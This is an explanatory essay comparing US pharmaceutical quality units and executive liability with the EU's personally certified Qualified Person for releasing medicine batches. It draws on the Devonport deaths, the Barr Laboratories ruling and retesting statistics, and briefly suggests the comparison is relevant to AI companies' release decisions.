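# US pharmaceutical quality units and executive liability compared with EU personal certification, and what each implies for AI companies

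## Who decides that a batch of medicine may be sold

Before a company may sell a medicine, a regulator must approve the product, and someone must then decide that each batch is fit to sell. In the United States, a department of the manufacturer makes that decision. The regulations call it the quality control unit, and people in the industry usually call it the quality unit. In the European Union, the decision belongs to a named individual, the Qualified Person (QP), whose minimum education and experience the law prescribes. In *Complying with European versus US GMPs* (BioPharm International, 2025), Siegfried Schmitt, a consultant at Parexel, describes this as a distinct difference between two otherwise similar systems and adds that a QP may be either a member of the quality unit or an independent consultant.

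Either way, the company that would earn money from the sale also pays the people who can stop it. Companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier developers) are in a similar position when they decide whether to release a model, so the drug industry's long experience with both arrangements is of some use to people working on AI governance.

### Why the law regulates the process as well as the product

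A batch is the quantity of a medicine that a manufacturer makes in one production run and releases or rejects as a whole. The US Code of Federal Regulations also uses the term "lot", which it defines as a batch, or an identified portion of one, with uniform character and quality within specified limits. Each lot carries a number that lets an investigator trace its complete history from manufacture to distribution.

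Most tests destroy the units tested, so a manufacturer can test only a small sample of each batch. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, gives the example of 100 tablets tested from a batch of 2 million in *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*. A small sample is unlikely to reveal rare defects. FDA's guidance for makers of sterile drugs describes a lot of 10,000 units of which 0.1 percent, or ten units, contain microbes. If a laboratory tests 20 units, the chance that all 20 are clean and the lot passes is about $0.999^{20}$, or 98 percent. The same test is much better at detecting widespread contamination. If one unit in ten is contaminated, the chance that all 20 are clean is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of finding even one of the ten contaminated units in the first lot, the laboratory would have to test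 about 2,600 units, more than a quarter of the lot.

That arithmetic holds only if the bad units are scattered at random, and sometimes they are not. In March 1972 five patients died at Devonport Hospital in England after receiving intravenous dextrose solution. Sir Keith Joseph, the Secretary of State for Social Services, told the House of Commons that all of the solution came from a single sub-batch made by Evans Medical (Hansard, 1972). Meers, Calder and colleagues, in *Intravenous Infusion of Contaminated Dextrose Solution*, traced the deaths to faulty sterilisation of part of a batch. A sample from the properly sterilised part would not have revealed the fault. When a member of Parliament proposed that hospitals test bottles two days before use, Joseph replied that a hospital cannot use a bottle once it has opened it for testing (Hansard, 4 May 1972).

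Regulators therefore look at how a company makes a medicine as well as at the finished product. FDA has said of sterile products that nobody can prove a lot is absolutely sterile without destroying every article in it, so assurance comes mainly from validation, which means showing beforehand that the sterilising process reliably works. Tests on the finished product are only supporting evidence. The legal rules for how companies make, test and document medicines are called good manufacturing practice (GMP). The US term is "current good manufacturing practice" (CGMP) because companies are expected to keep up with the technology.

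A US drug made in breach of CGMP is legally "adulterated" even if nothing is wrong with the drug itself, and FDA acknowledges that the risk from such a drug could be minimal. A reviewer's only evidence against releasing a batch may therefore be a gap in the cleaning record or an uninvestigated deviation (a departure from an approved procedure or specification), while every test result on the product is good. A colleague who wants to ship the batch can argue, perhaps correctly, that nothing is wrong with it.

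### How the two rules came about

In 1941, nearly 300 deaths and injuries followed the distribution of sulfathiazole tablets, an antibacterial medicine, tainted with the sedative phenobarbital. FDA's chronology of drug regulation, *Time Line*, dates the beginning of good manufacturing practice (GMP) to the drastic revision of manufacturing controls that came afterward. FDA published its first current good manufacturing practice (CGMP) regulations in June 1963 and made major revisions in 1971 and 1978 (FDA 1996). The 1978 version still governs quality units. FDA's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice in Manufacture, Processing, Packing, or Holding*, which accompanied that version, explains that technology and most manufacturers' own standards had moved on, so the existing rules were no longer "current", and that companies kept asking what the vaguer requirements meant. GAO, the audit office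 of the US Congress, counted 17 recalls of biological infusion products between January 1970 and November 1975 and associated six deaths with the recalled products, although officials cautioned that they could not prove the products had caused them. FDA's summary of its reasons for the 1978 revision does not rely on these cases.

FDA had proposed the revision in February 1976 and received about 2,000 pages of comments from 168 respondents. Some small manufacturers objected that the changes would cost more than they were worth and would not improve quality. One comment suggested that the regulations assign individual certification responsibility to persons within the company, which is close to what Europe had adopted the year before. FDA declined, replying that the quality control unit already had these responsibilities and that the assignment of individual responsibilities within a firm "should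 be left to the discretion of management". It did accept that a single person could be the quality control unit in a very small company. FDA thus chose not to require a named, personally responsible signatory, though it gave the idea only a short paragraph.

The European rule came out of trade policy. The Council of the European Communities' *Second Council Directive 75/319/EEC* (1975) was one of a series of laws meant to let medicines move freely between the member states of what is now the European Union. The Council wanted to stop one state from repeating controls that another had already carried out, which required minimum standards that every state could trust. One of these was that a person with minimum qualifications, the qualified person (QP), should supervise manufacture. A batch that had passed its controls in one member state was exempt from them in the next if it came with control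 reports signed by the QP. The Council mentioned no accident among its reasons, so there is no good ground for treating the Devonport deaths, which had happened only three years earlier, as the cause.

NSF, which trains QPs, says in its *Compliance Podcast* that the directive's drafters modelled the role on the French *pharmacien responsable*, a senior pharmacist who held corporate responsibility for the safety and legality of a company's medicines. France still required this person to be a board member in 2010, Bernd Renger and Oliver Schmidt reported that year in *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations*, published in Pharmaceutical Technology. The directive did not extend that rank to the rest of Europe. It obliged a manufacturer to have at least one QP permanently at its disposal, and Renger and Schmidt note that companies may place the QP anywhere in the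 hierarchy. They add that the role is much older than any common European rules on how to make medicines (GMP).

### Where commercial pressure enters

Commercial pressure here means pressure from deadlines, sales, costs or shortages to release a product when the evidence does not support releasing it. It falls most visibly on the reviewer who must sign. By then the company has paid for the ingredients and machine time, and customers may be waiting. Peter Gough, the guest on the NSF podcast, says that most batches are clearly acceptable or clearly defective, and that the difficult ones lie in a "grey zone", where a batch falls short of expectations but rejecting it may cause a shortage that harms patients more. He recalls an injectable antibiotic that turned pink through oxidation. It was technically out of specification, but regulators let the company keep supplying it until replacement stock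 was available because the colour made no meaningful difference to safety or efficacy. That seems sensible, and the regulators knew the facts when they agreed. But a manager who cares only about revenue can make the same argument about shortages, and the reviewer may have no easy way to tell whether concern for patients is the real reason.

Pressure can also affect how much a company chooses to find out. According to an article in Pharmaceutical Technology, there is no established procedure for adjusting release standards when a manufacturer tests a larger sample. The more units a laboratory measures against a fixed limit, the more likely one is to fall outside it by chance, so collecting extra data increases a company's risk of rejecting an acceptable batch and interrupting supply. In the article's account, the system therefore favours minimal testing. If so, a reviewer may face no pressure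 over a particular batch because the company never gathered the evidence that would have made the decision hard.

Managers influence whether a batch is released by deciding how many people work a shift and when a product must ship. Joseph told the Commons on 12 July 1972 (Hansard) that the committee investigating the Devonport deaths, led by the barrister C. M. Clothier, had found the fundamental cause to be human failings at Evans Medical, from simple carelessness to "poor management of men and plant". This places part of the blame above the workers at the steriliser, though it does not accuse anyone of putting profit first. EU and US rules both take some account of managers' influence. The Council of the European Communities obliged the holder of a manufacturing authorisation to enable the Qualified Person to do the job, for example by providing the necessary facilities. The FDA defended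 requiring written procedures by arguing that key staff may be absent without warning and less experienced people may have to replace them.

US regulations, as quoted in FDA guidance, require a manufacturer to investigate any unexplained discrepancy or failure thoroughly, whether or not it has distributed the batch, and to extend the investigation to other batches that the same problem may have affected. Devonport shows why investigating other batches matters. Within days, government inspectors reported that similar faults could have occurred in other batches of dextrose and of other solutions from the same factory, according to Hansard for 9 March 1972. An investigation costs money and may end in a recall. FDA explains that it cannot force a company to recall a drug, but that companies usually do so voluntarily or at its request, and that it can warn the public and seize the product if they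 refuse. So the people who must decide whether to reopen the decision on a batch often work alongside those who released it, or are the same people.

EU law places personal responsibility on the Qualified Person (QP), who signs for each batch and faces the pressure to release it. US law assigns approval to a department, the quality unit, but it can also hold liable the executives who apply that pressure. Under the responsible corporate officer (or Park) doctrine, a court can convict a manager who had the authority to prevent a violation, even if the manager did not know about it.

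### Four questions for comparing the models

This contrast doesn't make clear which arrangement resists pressure better, because much depends on details. Four questions cover most of those details, and they apply equally well to an AI company deciding whether to release a model.

1. Who can refuse, and can anyone overrule them? The current US text, in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, gives the quality unit the authority to approve or reject, and in the EU no batch may go on sale until a QP has certified it. Formal authority may not settle the matter if the refuser reports to the person who wants the sale. One commenter on the 1976 proposal complained of exactly this, saying that management could subordinate quality control to production and that this was a conflict of interest. FDA disagreed, answering that the rules gave the unit final responsibility for certain actions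 but did not dictate how a company should organise itself.

2. What happens to a person who refuses? A reviewer who holds up a valuable batch may lose a promotion or a job. The 1975 directive left the QP's relationship with the employer in place, but Council of the European Communities did require the company to inform the authority immediately if it replaced its QP unexpectedly. That makes it harder to remove an inconvenient QP quietly. It is no protection against dismissal as such.

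3. What happens to a person who approves wrongly? For Renger and Schmidt, the QP's personal responsibility and liability is the one major difference between the European and US systems. (Renger chaired the advisory board of the European QP Association, so he had some interest in the standing of the role.) Liability gives a reviewer a reason to refuse and something to say to an insistent manager. It could also make reviewers so cautious that they reject usable medicine. And if the signer alone is liable, the manager who did the insisting risks nothing personally.

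4. Who outside the company would find out? The QP's register of certified batches must remain available to inspectors for at least five years. FDA relies on its own inspections and on reports of possible defects from the public and the industry. Patients are poorly placed to help, because they usually cannot see, smell or feel that a medicine is defective. At Devonport it was the hospital's doctors who raised the alarm, after they suspected that the patients who had died had all received the same kind of infusion.

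## How a US quality unit approves or rejects a batch

Section 211.22 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, sets out the quality unit's powers in four short paragraphs. The first gives the unit the responsibility and authority to approve or reject all ingredients, containers, stoppers and caps, part-made material, packaging, labels and finished products. The unit may also review production records to make sure that staff made no errors, or that the company has fully investigated any they made. If a company pays a contractor to make its medicine, the company's own quality unit must still approve or reject what the contractor delivers.

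Under the other three paragraphs, the company must give the unit access to adequate laboratories and put the unit's responsibilities and procedures in writing, and staff must follow them. The unit also approves or rejects every procedure and specification that affects a medicine's identity, strength, quality or purity. This power may matter more than it seems to, because the unit uses it before any particular batch exists, when nobody has yet spent money on a batch that would fail under a strict limit.

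### From the warehouse to release

The unit makes many decisions about a batch before the final one. *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), which includes section 211.22, requires each lot of an ingredient to stay in quarantine until the unit releases it. The manufacturer must itself test the identity of every ingredient, but it may rely on the supplier's analysis for purity and strength if it periodically checks that the supplier's results are reliable.

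When staff weigh out an ingredient, a second person must confirm that the quality unit released it and that the weight is right. One person adds the ingredient to the batch and another verifies the addition. If automated equipment does this work, only one person needs to check it. At the end of each phase, staff compare the amount they produced with the amount the recipe should yield. The unit also approves or rejects partly made material during production, for example when a major step is complete.

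All of this goes into the batch record. It starts as a checked copy of the master recipe, which two people have already signed, and staff add to it as they work: dates, equipment, ingredient lots, weights, laboratory results, yields, label specimens, and the names of the people who performed and checked each significant step. The finished batch then goes into quarantine. Before the company ships any of it, the laboratory must confirm that it meets its final specifications, and the unit must review and approve the whole record. The unit must reject a medicine that fails its specifications. The company may reprocess a rejected batch, but only with the unit's approval, and the reprocessed batch must then meet the specifications.

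Much of the review is a search for discrepancies. Section 211.192 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Production record review*, requires an investigation of any that are unexplained, such as a yield above or below set limits. Suppose a recipe should produce 100,000 tablets and the line produces 106,000. Every tablet the laboratory tested may be fine, but the extra ones could be left over from a previous batch, or some tablets could be too light. Staff also count the labels issued, used and returned, and a mismatch outside narrow limits requires an investigation because some packs may carry the wrong label. In its *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements*, FDA adds that unusually high waste may need explaining too, and that in a few cases the cause was poor components or a badly developed process. The written investigation becomes part of the batch record,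 so an inspector can later see what the unit knew when it signed.

### Results outside the limits

A test result is "out of specification" when it falls outside the limits set in the product's approved application, in official standards or by the manufacturer. Such a result may mean that the batch is defective or that the measurement is wrong, and a company that wants to sell the batch has a reason to prefer the second explanation. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) describes how a company should determine which is true. The guidance covers chemical tests and is not binding, but the law requires companies to investigate failures and reject failing products.

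The investigation begins in the laboratory. The analyst should keep the test solutions and tell a supervisor, who checks the calculations, instruments and reference standards without assuming a cause. If the supervisor finds clear evidence of an error, such as a spilled sample, the laboratory may invalidate the result and replace it with a retest, but it must keep the original data on file. Without such evidence, the quality unit takes over. It leads a full investigation with manufacturing, engineering and any other department that might be involved, reviews how staff made the batch, and checks whether the problem has happened before. This stage often includes retests of the original sample.

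FDA inspectors have found companies that retest until they get a pass and then ignore the failure. FDA calls this "testing into compliance" and regards it as unscientific, because retesting can pass a bad batch even when every measurement is genuine. Suppose tablets must contain between 90 and 110 percent of the labelled dose, a batch truly contains 89 percent, and the laboratory's measurements scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of one percentage point. A single test has about a 16 percent chance of reading 90 or more. A laboratory that tests up to ten times has about an 82 percent chance of getting at least one pass.

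FDA wants the company to set the maximum number of retests in advance in a written procedure, based on how variable the test method is, and not to change it in response to the results. A second analyst, at least as experienced as the first, will often do the retesting. If the results are still unsatisfactory after the maximum number of retests, the company must reject the batch or hold it for further investigation. If nobody has found a laboratory error, passing retests do not cancel the original failing result, and the laboratory should report all the results to the quality unit.

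Averaging can also hide a failure. FDA gives the example of a first result of 89 percent followed by retests of 90 and 91. The average is 90, which passes, although the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak. Results of 80, 85 and 105 also average 90, but they suggest that the measurements are unreliable. In both cases, the unit should judge the individual results.

A quality unit can sometimes release a batch despite a failing test result. In FDA's example, an initial result of 89.5 percent is followed by seven retests between 98.8 and 99.1. The laboratory finds no error, production was normal, the process has a good history, and the other tests agree with the retests. The unit might reasonably conclude that the first result did not reflect the batch, although FDA tells it to "always err on the side of caution". A confirmed failure should end in rejection, but in practice the unit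 has the most discretion when an investigation is inconclusive. It must then weigh the evidence, and a manager who wants the batch released can argue for that.

### Barr Laboratories

*United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc* (Wolin, 1993) settled much of this. Barr was a generic drug maker with plants in New Jersey and New York. FDA inspectors criticised its testing in 1989 and 1991, and in February 1992 listed 75 criticisms at one plant and 47 at the other. The government sued that June, asking a court to suspend or recall many of Barr's products. The judge described the two sides as a humourless warden and an uncooperative prisoner.

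When a chemical test failed and the laboratory could not find out why, Barr had two more analysts retest the same sample. If both retests passed and the average of all three results was within limits, Barr released the batch. Barr would therefore have released a batch with a failing result of 89 and two passing retests of 91. Barr argued that other companies did the same, but Wolin held that a practice common in the industry can still break the law. Barr's own statistical expert, Sanford Bolton, testified that a company cannot discard a failing result because of two acceptable retests.

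Wolin ruled that retesting may not go on indefinitely. A company's procedure must set an end point for testing, and if the results are still unsatisfactory then, the company must reject the batch. Two passes out of three do not justify release. He left the right number of retests to scientific judgment, but he noted an FDA inspector's testimony that even five passes out of six would not overcome a failure, while seven out of eight possibly could. FDA's 2022 example also has seven passes and one failure.

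Wolin rejected one of the government's arguments, that a batch must be rejected after a single failing result unless the company can invalidate that result. He called this extreme, pointing out that one bad result in a million tablets would then be enough to reject the batch. That seems right, since more testing makes a chance failure more likely. His ruling also means that the law relies on the quality unit's honesty when the evidence is mixed.

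Wolin ordered the recall of 12 of the 15 batches the government wanted recalled. One was a batch of aspirin and codeine tablets. Among the first ten tablets Barr tested, one contained only 64.8 percent of its codeine dose, well below the lowest limit of 75 percent. Barr tested 50 more, all of which passed, and released the batch. The purpose of this test is to find variation between tablets, so the later passes did not show that the failing result was an error. Wolin let a batch of hydroxyzine capsules stay on the market despite several failing results, because Barr had investigated each problem thoroughly and based its decision on all the data.

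Barr also had to stop distributing 24 products until it had shown that its processes for making them were reliable. The Pink Sheet, a trade publication, reported that the judge gave Barr a year to finish the studies. According to the Pink Sheet, a later consent order required Barr to tell FDA about out-of-specification results on each reintroduced product for two years after FDA approved its validation, unless Barr had clearly documented a laboratory error. FDA applied the ruling beyond Barr by sending a summary to its district offices and revising its guide for inspectors of quality control laboratories to match, as the Pink Sheet reported in *Quality Control Lab Data Must Be Retained by Pharmaceutical Firms*.

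### What the rule leaves open

Barr's quality assurance department reported to the executive vice president of operations, Gerald Price. Wolin mentioned this when he introduced the defendants, but the remedies he ordered concerned testing, validation and recalls, and did not change the reporting line. He complained in a footnote that Barr had given final sign-off on failure investigations to an employee who had no scientific background and in whom Wolin had little confidence.

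Section 211.22 allows either arrangement. It names no individual, requires no degree or licence of the person who signs, and does not specify whom the head of the unit reports to. The general rule on personnel requires only that people have enough education, training or experience, in any combination, to do their jobs. A company can satisfy it with a highly qualified reviewer or with one who knows little beyond the paperwork.

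FDA has gone slightly further for medical gases such as oxygen. In its separate June 2024 rules for these products, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality unit* allows quality staff to do other work only if written controls keep the two roles apart and the other work does not subordinate the unit's responsibilities to another department. Section 211.22 has no such paragraph. The difference shows that FDA can write a rule against subordination, but this one covers people with two jobs, not a full-time quality head who reports to the head of production.

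For most medicines, the quality unit's independence depends on guidance. FDA's main statement on it is *Quality Systems Approach to Pharmaceutical CGMP Regulations* (2006), which uses "quality unit" to cover both quality control (testing the product) and quality assurance (overseeing the operations that produce it). The FDA Group's *Pharmaceutical Quality Assurance*, a consultancy's summary, quotes FDA as saying that it is "normally expected" that the development, manufacturing and quality units "will remain independent". A quality manager can cite this expectation in an argument, but it does not make a company's organisation chart unlawful.

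FDA had already accepted one-person quality units in very small firms before its 2006 guidance, which allows one person to do both production and quality work "in very limited circumstances". That wording first appeared in a draft on medicines for the earliest stage of human trials. BioPharm International's *Manufacturing Quality Systems Guidance Spurs Improvement* quotes Joe Famulare, then acting deputy director of FDA's office of compliance, as saying that the agency wanted to strike a balance, since the regulations emphasise a separate unit. The FDA Group presents the passage in the guidance as a warning against combining the roles. Someone who does both jobs has to review their own records, and nobody else in the company is responsible for challenging their decisions.

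### How the unit fails

A company can skip the quality unit's review altogether. *Batch Record Review as GMP Deviation cited in FDA Warning Letters* lists such FDA findings, including one company whose unit did not review or approve a batch record and another that had no quality unit. This is the easiest failure for an inspector to prove because the approval is missing.

Understaffing is less obvious. The regulations require enough qualified people to make, pack and hold medicines, and adequate laboratories for the unit, but they set no ratio of reviewers to batches. A reviewer with too many records can sign all of them after reading only a few, and the signatures look the same. Section 211.192 sets no deadline for investigations either, although Wolin read a limit of 30 business days into it. An inspector can at least count the investigations that have been open longer than that. FDA has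 criticised weak units in recent warning letters to companies in China, India and Malaysia. According to *Quality Unit Oversight Failures*, a commentary on those letters, FDA expects a unit to have enough authority, resources and expertise.

False records can mislead a quality unit even when it does its job properly, because reviewers mostly judge a batch from what other people wrote about it. The rules require second-person checks, complete laboratory data and limits on who can change computer records, to make the records more trustworthy. These measures help against carelessness and against one dishonest person, but much less if two operators sign for a check that neither of them made, or if a supervisor tells an analyst to delete a failing run. Barr once threw away initial failing results in its microbiology tests without evaluating them, according to testimony at the hearing. A reviewer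 who saw only the later results would have had no reason to object.

No provision lets an executive release a batch that the quality unit has rejected, so doing it openly would break the law. But a manager can get the same result less openly by asking for one more retest, arguing that an investigation was inconclusive, or giving the sign-off to someone more willing to approve the batch. The unit then approves the batch itself, and the file shows an ordinary release, so it is hard to say how often this happens. The known cases come mostly from litigation and insiders.

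### The four questions

On paper, the quality unit has strong power to reject a batch, and it must reject any batch that fails its specifications. The weakness is that section 211.22 leaves control of the unit's staff to management.

The section does not protect a reviewer who refuses to approve a batch. A company need not tell FDA that it has replaced its head of quality, whereas the 1975 European directive required such notice for a Qualified Person. A chief executive could also be unaware of a serious dispute over a batch without anyone having broken the notice rule. The regulations require companies to notify their responsible officials in writing of recalls, FDA inspection findings, regulatory actions, and investigations into complaints and returned or salvaged products. They do not require this notice for investigations of discrepancies and failed batches under section 211.192.

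If the unit wrongly approves a batch, the medicine is legally adulterated and the company is exposed to enforcement. FDA's regulations also make the person responsible for the failure subject to regulatory action, but they don't identify that person in advance, because the duty to approve belongs to a department. In the Barr case, the government sued the company and three executives, including Price, and the injunction bound the company, its officers and its employees. A junior reviewer who signs under pressure may therefore face less legal risk than the executive who applied the pressure. That is probably fairer, but it also gives the reviewer less reason to refuse.

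Outsiders learn of a bad decision mainly through inspection. A company must keep batch records for at least a year after the batch expires, and inspectors may read and copy them. If a batch of an approved medicine fails a specification after distribution, the company must tell FDA within three working days. Nobody has to report a batch that failed a test, passed its retests and then went on sale. At Barr, inspectors found the problems, but the company kept much the same practices through at least four years of FDA criticism, until the threat of a lawsuit made it change them.

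## How a named person certifies a batch in the European Union

A company in the European Union chooses the Qualified Person (QP) who releases its medicines, but the law limits whom it may choose and attaches that person's name to every release. The main rules are Articles 48 to 52 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), which replaced the 1975 directive and kept its QP role. Each member state must write the directive into its own law, so details such as the penalties for a careless QP differ from country to country.

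### Articles 48 to 52

Article 48 of *Directive 2001/83/EC* requires a company that holds a manufacturing authorisation to have at least one QP at its disposal "permanently and continuously". The directive also makes a QP a condition of getting the authorisation, alongside suitable premises and equipment. If a company's only QP resigns, it cannot lawfully release another batch until it finds a successor. That gives the QP some bargaining power, though less if a consultant could step in within days. Article 48 also lets the holder of the authorisation act as QP if qualified, so the owner of a small company may certify batches whose sale provides the owner's income.

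Under Article 49, a QP normally needs a university course of at least four years in pharmacy, medicine, chemistry, biology or a closely related subject, and two years of experience in testing medicines at an authorised manufacturer. The Barr employee who signed off failure investigations without a scientific background could not have been a QP. Article 50 let people who already did this work when the 1975 rules arrived continue without these qualifications, but few of them can still be working.

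Article 51 requires the QP to make sure that the company has made and checked each batch in line with national law and the marketing authorisation, the product's approval, which sets how the company must make and test it. For medicines from outside the EU, the QP must also make sure that a laboratory in a member state has tested the batch, unless an agreement with the exporting country removes that duty. The QP then certifies in a register that the batch meets these requirements.

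Article 52 requires member states to ensure that QPs do their duty, through either administrative measures or a professional code of conduct. Member states may also suspend a QP temporarily as soon as they open proceedings, before anyone has proved a failure. A reviewer in a US quality unit has no comparable status that a regulator could suspend.

A reform that the EU adopted in late 2026 will replace the whole directive. The Council of the European Union adopted its position on 28 September and the European Parliament gave its approval on 25 November, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *EU Pharma Package Approved* (2026). The texts appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December and enter into force on 23 December, according to *EU's new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month* (Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, 2026). Most of the new rules apply only 24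 months later. *EU Pharma Package* (2026), by the law firm Arthur Cox, notes that the existing rules continue to apply in the meantime, so Articles 48 to 52 remain the law until December 2028.

The EU's pharmaceutical reform appears to leave the QP's role almost unchanged. The compromise text of February 2026, the Council of the European Union's *Directive on the Union code relating to medicinal products for human use* (2026), still allows member states to demand control reports on vaccines and blood products signed by the QP, now under Article 153. The qualification requirements move to an annex. *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*, a trade commentary, says they "do not bring a real relief". The reform mainly concerns innovation, access to medicines and shortages.

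### What the QP does personally and what others may do

The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's GMP guide, explains how QPs should apply the directive. It has been in effect since April 2016. To release a batch, staff first check its manufacture and testing against set procedures. The QP then certifies it, and only then may the company move it into saleable stock. Until certification, the batch must stay in quarantine, either where the company made it or at another approved site, with physical or electronic safeguards against early shipment.

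The company that holds the marketing authorisation remains ultimately responsible for the medicine's safety, quality and efficacy over its lifetime, while the QP is responsible for the individual batch. Where several EU plants share the work, each must have its own QP, who signs a confirmation for that plant's part. The QP who certifies the finished batch may share responsibility with them, but only under a written agreement, which must also specify who assesses the effect of any deviation.

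Point 1.6 of the annex requires the QP to personally ensure three things before certifying, none of which concerns the medicine itself. The company's manufacturing authorisation must permit the certification, the QP must have met any extra duties under national law, and the register must record the certification.

Nearly everything of substance comes under point 1.7, which has 21 entries. The QP is responsible for securing them, but trained staff or outside parties may do the work. They cover the whole history of the batch:

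- The ingredients came from approved sources, and someone has audited the plants that made and tested the batch.
- The records are complete, and the manufacturing process still works as the company showed it did when it validated the process.
- The test results meet the specification in the marketing authorisation.
- Staff have taken every investigation, including those into failed tests, far enough to support certification.

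This division is practical because a QP cannot watch every weighing or repeat every test, and a medicine may have passed through half a dozen plants by the time it is packaged. But it also means the QP's personal signature rests mostly on other people's work, much as a US quality unit's approval does.

The European Commission accepts that the QP must rely on the company's pharmaceutical quality system (its procedures, training, records and internal checks), but says the QP should have "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". The annex does not define "well founded", and its rules on audits by outside parties are the best guide to its meaning.

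If a supplier outside the EU makes the active ingredient and the importer hires an auditor to visit the plant, the auditor's report must describe the production and laboratory procedures that matter for this product, not just state that the plant passed. The QP should ensure that someone has assessed and approved the report in writing, and needs access to the supporting documents. Before certifying a batch, the QP must know of any audit result that critically affects its quality. The QP should also ensure that auditors return at intervals that reflect the risk.

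The assurance also has to be current. If a QP learns that operators at a plant have signed for checks they never made, an audit from the previous year no longer supports reliance on that plant's records, even for batches whose records show no faults. The QP would have to find other evidence or stop certifying. This requirement does less to constrain a QP who avoids learning about such problems. The annex sets no minimum number of records the QP must read in person, so a lax QP can appear to comply until an inspection or a patient's injury exposes the problem.

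### Unexpected deviations and the signature

Section 3 of the European Commission's annex allows a QP to certify a batch despite an unexpected deviation from plan, provided the ingredients, packaging and finished medicine still meet their registered specifications. The company must investigate the deviation thoroughly and correct its root cause, and a risk assessment must conclude that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. For biological medicines, which come from living organisms or their cells, the assessment must allow for the possibility that a process change has unexpected effects.

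Suppose the marketing authorisation requires the company to dry a powder for 60 minutes, but a faulty timer lets it dry for 75. The finished tablets pass every test. The QP may certify the batch once staff have found and repaired the timer and shown that the extra 15 minutes made no meaningful difference. Staff may also keep samples in the stability programme, which tests stored tablets over time. If the company wants to dry future batches for 75 minutes, it may have to apply to the regulator to change the authorisation. If the same error happened a second and third time, the company would struggle to defend it as unexpected, because the repeats would suggest that nobody had corrected the cause.

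The rule gives the QP discretion over how the company made a medicine whose measured quality is acceptable. It does not cover a batch that fails its specification, and it does not settle whether a particular failed test shows that the quality is unacceptable.

The model certificate has fields for the product, batch number, destination countries, certification statement, and the QP's name, signature and date. In the statement, the QP certifies that all manufacturing stages took place "in full compliance with the GMP requirements of the EU". The certificate has no field for reservations, so a QP who accepts the long drying signs the same statement as for a flawless batch, and the reasons for accepting it remain in the company's files.

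A qualified person (QP) who wrongly certifies a batch can be suspended from the role and sometimes barred from the profession. In France, the role is filled by the responsible pharmacist, the model for the QP, who belongs to the national Order of Pharmacists. Under the French public health code, the order's disciplinary chamber can warn or reprimand pharmacists, ban them from practice for up to five years, or ban them permanently. If a defective batch injures patients, a QP may also face negligence charges under a country's general criminal law. These powers show what a QP risks in principle, but not how often authorities use them, and they do not prevent every bad certification.

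### Imported medicines and the agreement with the United States

When a medicine is made outside the EU, the importer needs an authorisation and its QP must certify the batch, because the European Commission treats importation and certification as the last stages of manufacture. Unless the EU has an agreement with the exporting country, a laboratory in a member state must identify all the ingredients, measure the amount of at least every active substance, and carry out any other tests the marketing authorisation requires.

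The importer may take the samples for these tests at the foreign plant if it can show that they represent the batch that arrives. It must audit the plant's sampling, study whether transport changes the product, and periodically test samples taken after arrival. If a test gives an unexpected result or a confirmed failure, the importer should notify the authority that supervises its site. MHRA's *Annex 16 QP certification and batch release frequently asked questions part 1* (2017), published while the UK still worked under EU rules, adds that laboratories should test samples from the foreign plant and from the arrived batch together until the data justify relying on the foreign samples alone.

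Under the mutual recognition agreement between the EU and the United States, the European QP no longer has to arrange a second full analysis of a batch made and tested in the United States if the manufacturer supplies a batch certificate. In the certificate, the person responsible for releasing the batch must certify that the batch complies with the European marketing authorisation. The agreement dates from 1998, but its part on medicines became fully effective only in July 2019, when the FDA had accepted the inspectorates of every member state. Each side now generally relies on the other's inspections of factories in the other's territory.

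The agreement does not change the rest of the QP's job. The importer still needs its authorisation, the batch must still meet EU GMP and the EU marketing authorisation, and a QP must still certify it. Either side may carry out its own inspection if it sees a reason to. Some products fall outside the agreement, including human blood and plasma. A US quality unit still cannot release a medicine onto the European market, and a QP's signature does not replace the quality unit's approval in the United States.

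Repeating tests on millions of tablets from a well-run factory wastes time and money, so the waiver seems sensible for most batches. But when a batch has a disputed test result, the waiver removes a second analysis by a laboratory that did not make the first measurement and does not work for the plant.

### One batch for two markets

Suppose a plant in the United States makes 400,000 antibiotic tablets and packs half for the US and half for the EU. Both approvals require the tablets to contain between 95 and 105 percent of the labelled dose. The first test gives a result of 94.2 percent. The laboratory finds no error in that test, and a retest gives 98.7 percent. Hospitals in both markets are short of the drug. At 20 tablets per patient, each half would treat 10,000 people.

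A sales manager might want to ship at once because the latest result is good, but the US quality unit cannot properly agree until it has completed the investigation and every retest that the company's written procedure requires. If all the remaining retests pass and the production records show nothing unusual, the unit may reasonably decide that the 94.2 result did not reflect the batch, and approve the batch.

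That approval is enough to sell the American half. The European half goes to an importer, in Ireland for example, and stays in quarantine until the importer's QP certifies it.

| | American half | European half |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The plant's quality unit | The importer's QP, after the US unit has approved the batch |
| Main documents | Batch record, every test result, investigation report | The plant's batch certificate, investigation report, audit reports, agreement between the sites |
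| Who signs | Whoever the company's procedures authorise within the unit | The QP, by name, in the certificate and the register |
| What a refusal costs | All 400,000 tablets, because the QP would have no valid certificate from the plant | 200,000 tablets, while the American half can stay on sale |

The batch certificate may not give the QP enough information, because it could report a passing result and a statement of compliance but leave out an earlier failed test. The European Commission expects the QP to know that staff have completed all investigations to a sufficient level, so the agreement between the plant and the importer should require the plant to report failed tests. If it does not, or if the plant has left out failures before, the QP does not have good grounds to rely on the plant.

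With the full file, the QP faces the same scientific question as the US unit and may answer it differently. The QP could order a new test in Ireland, because the agreement removes the duty to test but still allows testing. The 94.2 would count even after another passing result, but the new result would come from people with no stake in defending the plant's first decision. If the QP concludes that the batch is below 95 percent, the QP cannot certify it under the rule on unexpected deviations, because that rule requires the medicine to meet its specification.

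Annex 16 contains no exception for shortages. The QP may know that 10,000 patients are waiting, but the certificate concerns only whether the batch complies. A company that believes patients would be better off with a slightly weak antibiotic than with none can put the case to the regulator, as the maker of the pink antibiotic did, and the regulator then weighs the shortage. The US quality unit is in the same position.

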